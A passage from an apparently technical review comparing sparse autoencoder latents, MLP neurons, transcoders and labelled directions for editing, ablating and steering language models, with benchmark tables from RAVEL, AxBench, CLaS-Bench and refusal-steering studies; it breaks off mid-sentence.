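Recent SAEs for Gemma 2 2B tend to score a little over 0.7. Chanin (2026) measured 0.706 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the average of 0.676 for changing the intended fact and about 0.736 for keeping the others. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 0.717 for one set of SAEs trained on 50 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.87 by training a mask together with a version of DAS.

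The 0.15 gap between latents and DAS is much too large to be noise. The standard deviation was 0.001 when Chanin repeated the test five times on the same SAE. It was 0.009 across the five training runs behind the 0.717 average, so a difference of 0.01 between two SAEs could easily be luck. RAVEL also did better in Chanin's audit than targeted probe perturbation, another test in the same suite, which gave SAEs worse scores the longer they trained.

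A high RAVEL score still doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values, or with the decoder directions kept close to their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. The mask probably accounts for much of this performance. It is trained on labelled examples and can select from 73,728 latents, so it may be able to combine directions that mean little individually into a useful edit. If so, the scores for latents depend on supervision almost as much as those for DAS.

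### Is the comparison fair to SAEs?

A defender of SAEs could argue that DAS has an unfair advantage because it trains on the same kind of questions as the test, while most SAEs train on general text and have to represent everything in it. The results would then show only that a specialised method beats a general one.

The original RAVEL experiments on Llama 2 7B tested the methods on cities and other entities they had not seen in training and, separately, on familiar entities with new prompts. The table gives the disentangle scores in percent.

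| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Mask on coordinates | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained to keep other facts | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The best version of DAS led the latents by 18.8 points on entities that appeared in training but by only 11.5 on new ones, so part of its lead seems to come from training on the same entities. This probably inflates DAS's results in the GPT-2 experiment too, where all the test cities also appeared in training.

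But giving the SAE more relevant training data didn't close the gap. The SAE in this table had trained on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the entities, 100,000 for each entity type, and its latents still scored slightly below the 50 or so expected from making no edit. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because a linear classifier chose its latents, with no training on swaps, and the edit discarded its reconstruction error.

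*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests the effect of training data more cleanly, on a different task. GPT-2 small had to supply the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. SAEs trained on such sentences allowed better edits than SAEs trained on general text, but they still did significantly worse than feature directions computed from labels. Unlike on RAVEL, fixing the decoder at random directions did a lot of harm, making the specialised SAEs about as poor as the general ones.

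So the training data probably explains part of the gap between DAS and latents, but it can't explain why latents fail to beat residual coordinates. Nobody trained the coordinates to represent anything, and in the experiments on GPT-2, Gemma and Llama 3.1, the researchers chose coordinates and latents with the same kind of mask and the same labels. If latents matched the facts the model stores, they should have clearly outperformed the coordinates.

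The labels DAS needs are also a smaller burden than the reply suggests, because a researcher who wants to change a known fact must already know the old and new answers, and those are most of what DAS needs for training. An SAE has a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, but RAVEL doesn't test that.

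## Disabling one task and sparing the others

To remove a model's ability to add but keep its knowledge of science, a researcher has to find the units it uses for addition and ablate them. Li and Subramani tried this with six tasks and found that SAE latents and MLP neurons were about equally specific. This counts against the prediction from superposition that SAE latents should be more specific, although only one of their five models had SAEs.

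### Finding the units that a task uses

The six tasks were:

- Addition: adding two-digit numbers.
- Boolean logic: working out whether an expression such as "true and not false" is true.
- Indirect object identification (IOI): completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben met before Anna gave the book to" with the right name.
- CopyColors: answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage.
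- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge: answering multiple-choice questions about school science.

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

A circuit is a set of units that together produce a behaviour. To build one, Li and Subramani first gave every unit an attribution score on each example. The simplest such score multiplies the unit's change in activation by the gradient, but it can miss important units. Suppose the output rises with a neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted version. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero, even though removing the neuron would lower the output by 1. Li and Subramani's main method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The average gradient between 0 and 3 is 1/3, so the score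 is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the drop in output.

A task's circuit consists of the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani built some circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and others from MLP neurons. The table shows the specificity gap in points of accuracy, averaged over the six tasks. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task no more than ablating another task's circuit does.

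| Model | Components | Neurons | Neurons, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 1.1 | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 26.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Attention heads and MLP blocks are too coarse for disabling one task and sparing the others, because different tasks need the same ones. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. A task's circuit contained about 23 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, so disabling any one task meant switching off most of the MLP blocks. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification (IOI) were identical. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at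 the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task.

Ablating only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's usually damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, except those of ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which draw on the same set of exams. Ablating a task's neuron circuit therefore harmed that task much more than the others.

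### MLP neurons against latents

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment for Gemma 2 2B with latents from the public Gemma Scope SAEs, using one SAE with about 16,000 latents after each of the 26 layers. The gaps in this table are percentages of each task's original accuracy.

| Measure | Components | MLP neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the whole model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
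| Average number ablated | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Average specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Neurons and latents also gave similar results on each individual task, with gaps that differed by at most 8 points. Ablating the addition units, whether neurons or latents, removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. Ablating the units for CopyColors or either of the two ARC tasks removed between 55% and 72% of the model's accuracy on that task.

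With both methods, the model lost an average of 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks when another task's units were ablated. Using either method to remove the model's ability to add would probably also make it noticeably worse at answering science questions.

Some of this damage is hardly a side effect, since ARC Easy and ARC Challenge test much the same ability and disabling one should harm the other. If one lost 60% when the other's units were ablated, an average loss of 28% over five circuits would mean that ablating the four less closely related circuits caused an average loss of 20%. But none of the other five tasks is as closely related to addition, which lost about as much overall.

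The two edits had about the same target effect, which makes this a fairer test than most of those on removing concepts. But the effect may have been as large as it could get. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. By falling to that level, Gemma would lose 56% of its accuracy on ARC Challenge, 70% on ARC Easy and 75% on CopyColors, so both edits seem to have left it more or less guessing. Smaller circuits might have disabled the tasks just as well with less damage elsewhere, and latents and neurons might have differed at those sizes. Larger neuron circuits were less specific. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons on each example instead of the top 10%, the average gap over the five models fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

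### Ten times fewer latents

The selection rule could explain why 2,242 neurons were selected but only 226 latents, so the difference is not necessarily evidence that latents capture a task more compactly. On each example, the top 10% of neurons was taken from all 239,616, which gives about 24,000. The top 10% of latents was taken only from the 10,700 to 31,100 with a nonzero score on that example, which gives 1,070 to 3,110. The rule therefore selected roughly 8 to 22 times fewer latents than neurons before the researchers looked at which ones recurred.

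The average also hides large differences between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuit had about 6,900 neurons for CopyColors, 850 for addition and only 170 for ARC Challenge. Yet ablating those 170 neurons seems to have reduced the model to guessing on ARC Challenge. So disabling a task doesn't always require ablating thousands of neurons, and ablating the largest circuits may cause much of the damage to other tasks.

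The random controls suggest that the latent edit was less selective than the neuron edit in one respect. On some tasks, ablating the circuit's latents did more damage than ablating random ones, but the difference was at most 75% of the original accuracy. Since ablating the addition circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition, ablating random latents must have removed at least a quarter. With neurons, the difference reached 103% on one task, so ablating random neurons must have done no harm there. The choice of controls partly explains this contrast, because the random latents were drawn from those active on some example of the task, while the random neurons could be ones that contribute little to it. Still, some of the damage from ablating another task's latents may come from removing active latents of any kind.

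Other work with closely matched controls found that the choice of latents does matter. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compared ablating small groups of chosen latents at the last token of a prompt with ablating random groups that fired about as often and as strongly. Ablating the chosen latents did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. In one case, ablating five chosen latents lowered accuracy to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the random ones. Some of the latents also recurred across distinct tasks, so tasks can share latents just as they can share neurons.

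### Two tasks that survived

Boolean logic and IOI had no specificity gap with neurons, latents or components. On Boolean logic, Gemma 2 2B answered 51% of the test examples correctly, which is about chance for questions with two possible answers, so the model had no ability for ablation to remove. If both tasks' gaps are treated as exactly zero, the average gap for the other four tasks is about 45% for neurons and 42% for latents.

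On indirect object identification (IOI), the model started with perfect accuracy and kept it after Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents in the circuit. They then ablated the top 10% of latents for each example separately. This lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which reduced its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the latents shared across examples represent the sentence template, while the latents that identify the correct name differ between sentences.

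This is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that a task's circuit often misses most of the top units on individual examples. On average, Li and Subramani's neuron circuits covered only 9.4% of the top neurons on an example, and their latent circuits covered 17.3% of the top latents. Most of the difference came from addition, where the latent circuit covered 41% and the neuron circuit 4%. Both covered very little on the two ARC tasks and Boolean logic. When units had to recur on three quarters of the examples instead of half, the latent circuits covered at most 8.4% on any task. Component circuits covered at least 91%, but only by including most of the MLP blocks.

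A task circuit leaves out some of the parts that the model uses for the task. Ablating the circuit may therefore remove the ability on most prompts but leave it on others, and ablating more units to remove it on the rest will probably cause more side effects.

### How far to trust the tie

Neurons were specific under both methods of ablation, and mean ablation raised the gap in all five models. Li and Subramani averaged each neuron's activation over corrupted prompts for the task they were testing, so an ablated neuron still made its typical contribution for prompts of that kind. They didn't try mean ablation on latents, which might have gained as much from it. Latents have therefore only been shown to tie with neurons ablated by the less favorable of the two methods.

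The attribution method doesn't make much difference either. Li and Subramani also tried RelP, which approximates the model's nonlinear parts with linear ones before computing the gradient. Of the neurons that RelP or EAP-IG chose for the same task, only 16% were chosen by both. But the RelP circuits had an average gap of 26.8 points, close to the 29.4 for EAP-IG. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons and latents again gave similar results.

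The comparison with latents is narrower, covering one model of 2.6 billion parameters with one SAE per layer. Li and Subramani also tried SAEs four times as large on three tasks, but reported only how often the latents recurred and how much the circuit mattered, not specificity. The latents came from a different place in the model than the neurons, and holding the SAEs' reconstruction errors fixed may have hidden some of the damage from ablating the latents.

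The five models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and a larger model might have the capacity to keep its tasks more separate. No task required more than a short answer, and side effects were measured only as losses of accuracy on the other five tasks, so these measurements would not have detected damage to the model's French or its ability to write a coherent paragraph.

### Why earlier comparisons favored latents

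Marks and colleagues had to ablate far fewer latents than neurons to destroy subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues used the same benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B and found that much of the difference came from two choices in earlier work.

In each test, the model has to continue a phrase such as "The secretaries near the car" with "have" rather than "has". Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. If $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, $\bar{C}$ is the model with only the circuit set to its average, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average, then

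$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model and 0 with everything averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

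Earlier researchers had built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of from MLP neurons. A single active neuron $h_j$ adds $h_j w_j$ to the output, which usually changes nearly all of its coordinates a little. To keep that contribution, a circuit of output coordinates has to include most of them, while a circuit of neurons has to include only $h_j$. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores, and they attribute this to the neurons' privileged basis.

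The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the latent circuits, and the attribution method accounted for the rest of the gap. Earlier studies used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models and takes many passes through the model to give an accurate estimate. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten required by their version of integrated gradients.

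In the MLP blocks of recent models, each neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, $g$ and $u$ (leaving out a nonlinear function). Multiplying each number by its gradient gives $gu$, so the total is $2gu$, which counts the neuron twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step. Otherwise, passing through an MLP block would double a path's apparent importance.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Switching to RelP made little difference for latents from SAEs on the MLP output and didn't improve the results for residual-stream SAEs. Neurons also performed nearly as well as latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The figure of 200 isn't comparable with Li and Subramani's 2,242, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two different tokens as two units, and because grammatical agreement in short template sentences is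 a simple task.

### A small circuit can still have large side effects

Sparsity, faithfulness and completeness describe how a circuit relates to one task, so they don't measure the side effects of ablating it. If the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement were also essential for arithmetic, ablating them would ruin the model's arithmetic, but the circuit's scores would be the same. Faithfulness is especially uninformative about side effects, because measuring it involves ablating everything except the circuit.

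Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues describe look risky to remove. For phrases with another noun between the subject and the verb, one of the most important neurons is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so setting the neuron to zero would affect both.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From the 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, so suppressing that group to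 erase facts about Dallas might well disturb facts about Houston too.

The scores may not be fully reliable even as descriptions of the target task. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* shows that measured faithfulness depends heavily on the details of the ablation, and that two well-known circuits were much less faithful than reported when measured with a more precise method. Arora and colleagues did, however, find the same ranking whether they used mean or zero ablation, and with or without paired prompts.

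### The case for transcoders

Researchers who favor learned units could reply that SAEs are the wrong ones to test. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that takes the input of an MLP block and predicts its output, again through a large number of units that are mostly inactive. It learns an approximation of what the block does, whereas an SAE learns to describe an activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argued that this lets a researcher describe how units interact in general and not just on one prompt. (Papers on transcoders usually call these units features.)

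There is some evidence that transcoders recover a block's parts better than SAEs do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors, so learned directions can be checked against them. A transcoder's directions matched the true vectors 52.6% more closely than an SAE's did, as measured by cosine similarity. Li and Subramani's tie does not settle how transcoders would do, since they did not test any.

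In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case for using learned units instead of neurons. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. When they replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer model with their largest such transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts. They grant that applying the same method to MLP neurons could still be useful, but they judge that the clearer and smaller circuits make the transcoders worth training. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, broadly supports the method as a way to discover structure.

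Arora and colleagues object that *Circuit Tracing* also used a weak neuron baseline. It kept the neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold and zeroed the rest, although it could have traced neurons with the same gradient-based method it used for transcoder units.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active MLP neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct the result. The predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. So some of what transcoders capture seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour.

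Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder unit fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder units at their highest activations, but less so at weaker ones. In one example, Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three neurons that each had other uses, while the transcoder had units that combined a few neurons into a cleaner representation of the colour. A transcoder may well be the better tool for removing such a specific concept.

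For broader abilities, the choice between ablating neurons and ablating transcoder units may matter less than it seems, because many transcoder units closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the input and output weights of each unit with those of every neuron in the block. In the later layers, units that closely matched a single neuron accounted for more than half of all activations. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Ablating the transcoder units that matched those neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and none of the other units had a strong effect.

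A matched transcoder unit could still be safer to ablate than its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such units typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, and on a subset of the same tokens. If the tokens that the unit skips are mostly unrelated to the target, ablating the neuron would disturb them slightly, while ablating the unit would not affect them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how closely the two approximate the model but did not measure faithfulness under interventions, so whether firing on fewer tokens reduces side effects in practice remains open.

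## Steering along labelled directions and along latents

Steering means pushing a model's activations along a direction while it runs, usually to get more of some behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or answering in French. The direction can come from labelled examples, and is then often called a steering vector, or it can be the decoder direction of an SAE latent. A latent's gate limits the side effects of ablating it, but most of that advantage is lost when the latent is turned up. In most comparisons, steering with latents has worked less well than steering with the best labelled directions, and strengthening a single latent has sometimes badly damaged unrelated abilities. Researchers have seldom tested steering with neurons, but neurons did well in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares neurons, labelled directions and latents under one protocol.

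### When the gate stops helping

Steering adds the same vector to every token, whereas the effect of projecting out a direction or ablating a latent depends on the token. Suppose three tokens have components of 0.3, 2 and 6 along a direction $d$. A latent with this direction and a firing threshold of 1 has activations of 0, 2 and 6. The table shows the multiple of $d$ that each edit adds.

| Edit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
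|---|---|---|---|
| Add $4d$ | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Clamp the latent to 4 on every token | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| Clamp the latent to 4 only where it fires | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Double the latent | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| Project out $d$ | −0.3 | −2 | −6 |
| Ablate the latent | 0 | −2 | −6 |

To suppress a concept, researchers can ablate the latent on every token except the first. To make a model bring up a concept unprompted, they have to change tokens where the latent is inactive, so they add its decoder direction or clamp the latent on every token. Where the latent is inactive, both edits amount to adding a steering vector, so any difference in side effects must come from the direction and strength.

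Clamping a latent can also weaken the concept it was meant to strengthen, as clamping to 4 does on the third token. Duan steered by addition to avoid this.

The effects of steering at every token can also build up as the model writes. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how activations can drift out of their normal range, which makes the text repetitive. Keeping the component along the steering vector within a fixed range consistently improved fluency.

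The strength of a push can depend on the context even without an SAE. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use the edit

$$x' = x + (c \cdot x + b)\, d,$$

where they learn $c$ and $b$ for each layer from ten example answers per task. With $c = 0$ this is an ordinary steering vector, and with $c = -d$ and $b = 0$ it projects out $d$. Ablating a latent has almost the same form, with a gate added. Across 11 tasks and four models, the learned strength beat a fixed one in nearly every case. It could even push the sentiment of two fields in the same answer in opposite directions.

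Adding a gate doesn't necessarily make steering more effective. Hsu and colleagues also tested scaling a fixed push by a probe's output, and this did no better than applying the push everywhere.

### Success against coherence

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B towards ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. The models continued 210 open-ended prompts for 30 tokens each. An edit counted as successful if the topic's word appeared in the text, and another language model rated how coherent it was.

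The researchers derived steering vectors and probes from 200 pairs of sentences. On Gemma, they also tested ReFT-r1, a supervised dictionary with one direction per concept, learned from labelled examples. They also adapted the logit lens and the tuned lens for steering. The logit lens multiplies an activation by the model's final output matrix to score how strongly the activation promotes each token, and the tuned lens adds a learned linear correction. To steer, they raised one token's score and converted the scores back into an activation.

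Plotting coherence against success makes it possible to compare the methods at equal target effect. The logit lens and tuned lens reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while coherence stayed within a point of its normal average. Latents, probes and steering vectors had much worse trade-offs. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

The test favored the lenses, because success meant producing a particular word and a lens edit directly raises that word's score. The lenses were less useful for broader concepts, and the logit lens couldn't steer towards French at all. No method was consistently good for religion, gendered language and French, and one latent edit made a model describe the piano as a "Christian Muslim".

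Two problems probably limited how well steering along the latents worked. The researchers did not add the reconstruction error back, and the latents' labels were unreliable. A latent labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans instead, and strengthening it did not always produce the word "coffee".

Human labels didn't guarantee good steering either. The probes classified their sentences with 100% accuracy, but changing the text took large edits along the probes' directions, perhaps because the probes had picked up incidental patterns in the training sentences.

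### AxBench and the dispute over labels

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a larger comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and one with a zero on any rating scores 0.

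| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 |

The latents did worst of these four methods, but the difference of means, a simple labelled direction, was not far ahead. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, so how a researcher uses the labels matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues steered with a latent by adding its decoder direction, just as they added the difference of means, so the comparison is a fair test of the directions but does not test the gate.

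A low score also doesn't necessarily mean large side effects, because a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, the same as gibberish. Steering with a mislabelled latent will often produce these fluent but off-concept answers.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that bad labels explain much of the result. For tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", they picked latents in Gemma 2 9B that fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They then steered with each latent at 20 strengths. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as *AxBench* reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, though prompting still did better.

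This is good evidence that some latents steer well, but weaker evidence that latents can replace labelled directions, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between latents and tags, up to 50 per forum. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that no latent matches it. The method also needs labels, which removes one of the SAE's main advantages. They also describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and say this makes it less useful in production.

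### Changing a name with two latents

Latents have come closest to labelled directions on a narrow task with specialised SAEs. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda edited GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence with the recipient's name. They described each sentence by the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two came first. For each possible value, they calculated a direction. The one for Ben as recipient is

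$$u_{\text{Ben}} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{recipient is Ben}) - \text{mean}(a),$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention heads under study. To change the recipient to Carl, they subtracted $u_{\text{Ben}}$ and added $u_{\text{Carl}}$.

The latent edit removed or added at most two latents in total, chosen to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from a real sentence about Carl. An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the real activation.

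They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because accuracy can be misleading. An SAE could devote a separate latent to each combination of two names and an order, about 100,000 latents. Swapping one of these latents for another would give perfect accuracy by replacing everything, without separating the recipient from the giver. If the original latent accounted for the whole reconstruction, the edit's magnitude would be 1, which would reveal the problem.

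The poor results for latents mentioned earlier came from standard SAEs. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, did much better, and TopK SAEs were competitive with the labelled directions. They did best when the researchers chose latents freely for each edit, and less well when the researchers chose latents that fired mainly on sentences with the relevant name.

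The conditions were close to ideal for the latents. The SAEs had trained on sentences of this kind, and the TopK SAEs used three latents at a time, matching the number of attributes. Makelov and colleagues also needed the activation from the desired sentence to choose the latents. So latents can be about as precise as labelled directions, but here they had to provide much of the information that labels provide. They did not test whether the edits affected anything beyond this task.

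### What strengthening refusal did to mathematics

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, directly tested how steering affects unrelated abilities. They identified the latents that fired while Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They chose the latent that most reliably increased refusals and clamped it to a high value throughout the text, adding back the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

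The comparison methods were a system prompt about safety and attention steering, which makes some attention heads focus on that prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful and harmless requests refused from the WildGuard dataset, and the percentage accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

| Edit | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
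|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping the latent to 12 cut maths accuracy by more than half and left MMLU accuracy not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the lower scores came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the other options.

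Small changes in steering strength had large effects. Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by about 5 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 34 points.

Clamping the latent to 10 had nearly the same target effect as attention steering, but it lowered scores on both benchmarks slightly less and caused fewer refusals of harmless requests. The prompt lowered benchmark scores almost not at all but had a much weaker effect on these harmful requests. It worked better than the stronger clamp against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reducing their success rate from 56% to 29%, while the clamp reduced it to 33%.

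Goyal and Daumé separate damage to general abilities from damage to behaviour closely related to the target, and this latent caused both. Their third test is whether the related behaviour stays intact on inputs the researcher did not have in mind. For example, an edit meant to stop a model refusing harmless requests should not make the model easier to trick into answering harmful ones.

Clamping a latent for Western philosophy also lowered the benchmark scores, in some cases by more than steering refusal did, and made the model claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where strengthening refusal raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 60% to 80% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%.

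O'Brien and colleagues did not test steering along a labelled refusal direction, so their results don't show that steering with a latent is worse. They steered with the latent on every token, including those in maths problems, and steering along a labelled direction in the same way might well have done similar harm. They suggest using a separate classifier to detect harmful requests and steering only on those.

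### Latents that moved other biases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined 29 latents related to bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of 34 million in the SAE. The researchers added each latent's direction throughout the prompt and the answer, at strengths between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on medical questions changed little for any of the 29 at strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply at higher strengths.

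Even within the safe range, latents affected behaviour that their labels didn't suggest, and general benchmarks alone would have missed these side effects. Raising a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Raising the "pro-life" latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while raising a latent about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9.

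Some of the wider effects were beneficial. Strengthening a latent for considering multiple perspectives reduced several kinds of bias, including age bias by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

The link between abortion and immigration may not be due to superposition, because prompts produced a similar link. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) told the model to hold various views on abortion and then asked it about both subjects. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, in the shares of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers.

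| Change | Anti-abortion | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro-life" latent, from −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 |
| Prompt, from mildly for abortion rights to mildly against | +70.2 | +35.2 |
| Prompt, from strongly for abortion rights to strongly against | +55.0 | +7.6 |

With the mild prompts, the side effect was about half the target effect, a slightly higher ratio than with the latent. The strong prompts look much more specific, but partly because the strong prompt in favour of abortion rights produced 41% anti-immigration answers, compared with 16% for its milder version. The model may have learned that people's views on the two subjects are correlated. If so, some of the side effect comes from that correlation, and a cleaner direction wouldn't remove it.

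Studies of steering along labelled directions have found comparable problems. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), the size of a side effect depends mostly on the affected behaviour, so some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever a researcher steers. Whether the affected behaviour increases or decreases depends on the particular pair of steered and affected behaviours.

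### Steering with neurons

*CLaS-Bench* tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, which measure how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is to the question.

The neuron method finds neurons that are active mainly in one language. It then adds a multiple of their average activation in the target language or replaces their activation with it, and can also switch off neurons for other languages. The benchmark loosely defines a neuron as an element of a layer's hidden representation, but these are probably MLP neurons, because the selection method comes from earlier work on MLP neurons.

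| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 |
| Neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Probe direction | 48.6 |
| SAE latents | 42.3 |

Steering with neurons worked better than steering with latents in all 32 languages. It also beat the difference of means in eight, including German and Hindi, but did much worse in some others, such as Danish (54 against 90). This is a strong result for neurons, though output language may be an easy case because some neurons specialise in it. The edits also changed many neurons at once, so they don't show that editing a single neuron would be precise.

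The low score for latents is harder to interpret. The benchmark does not steer along one latent, but along the difference between the average latent activations in two languages. If $\bar{x}$, $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{e}$ are the average activation, latents and reconstruction error in the target language $t$ and the source language $s$, then

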